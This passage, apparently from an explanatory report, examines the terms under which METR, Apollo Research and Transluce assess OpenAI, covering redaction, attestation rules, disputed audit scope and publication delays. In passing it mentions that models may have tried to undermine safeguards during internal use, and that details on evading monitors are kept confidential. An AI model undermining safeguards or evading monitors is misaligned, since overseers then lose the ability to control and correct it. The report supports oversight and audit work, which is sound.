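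METR's reports on the four companies and on Hugging Face helped readers more. Each opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions. Wijk and colleagues explain that they and OpenAI tried to agree on how to describe each redaction. Because of the opening statement, if OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides couldn't agree on a description, readers would at least have learned that something important was missing.

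Apollo Research's terms, which thezvi quotes, also bar it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, called an *attestation*. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs. If the logs no longer exist, it needs OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

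The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or a misunderstood remark. But it gives the company the most control over information that exists only in people's memories, and getting that information is a main reason to interview them. Readers also can't tell from a refusal whether the engineer was wrong, the matter was confidential or the company was embarrassed.

Apollo disclosed a limit on its work long before its first report was due. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI intended to give, and was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision while talks were continuing (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Apollo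 had already said that the pilot's terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

If Meinke is right and the scope stays that narrow, Apollo could give at most a qualified opinion on whether training encouraged models to undermine safeguards. It would have to disclaim an opinion on whether any model had tried to do so during internal use. Chen's reaction also suggests that evaluators may strain a relationship by speaking openly about their limits, even though Apollo had made OpenAI's agreement to such openness an essential part of the pilot.

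### Confidentiality and credibility

Developers have good reasons to check a report before publication. METR itself argues that developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders who won't pass them on, and that they can reasonably check for accidental disclosures. A developer that expected everything to be published would show reviewers much less. The Straits Times notes that AI companies also worry that evaluators could take information to rivals. Some findings are dangerous to publish too early, because an attacker can use a weakness until it is fixed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists time to fix findings before publication among the principles that OpenAI wants assessors to follow.

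The argument against these controls is that readers can't rely on a report if the company under review decides what they see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI wouldn't have the final say on much of the subject matter or set different terms for each assessor. Mother Jones discloses in the article that its parent company has sued OpenAI, which gives it an interest of its own.

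Confidentiality is easiest to justify for technical details, such as the steps for evading a monitor. It is rarely a good reason to remove a conclusion, and almost never a good reason to hide that something was removed. The need for repairs can justify delaying publication until a fixed date, after which the reviewers can publish whether or not the company has finished. Without a fixed date, the company could delay publication indefinitely by saying it was not yet satisfied with its repairs.

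Someone else can also read the full version and check whether the redactions were justified. Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI, subject to redactions, and will give the complete text to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. A check by a regulator would be more convincing than one by the company's own committee.

Transluce's agreement also prevents it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which goes well beyond protecting technical details. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an unreleased model, so under the same rule Wijk and colleagues could have published almost nothing about what those agents did.
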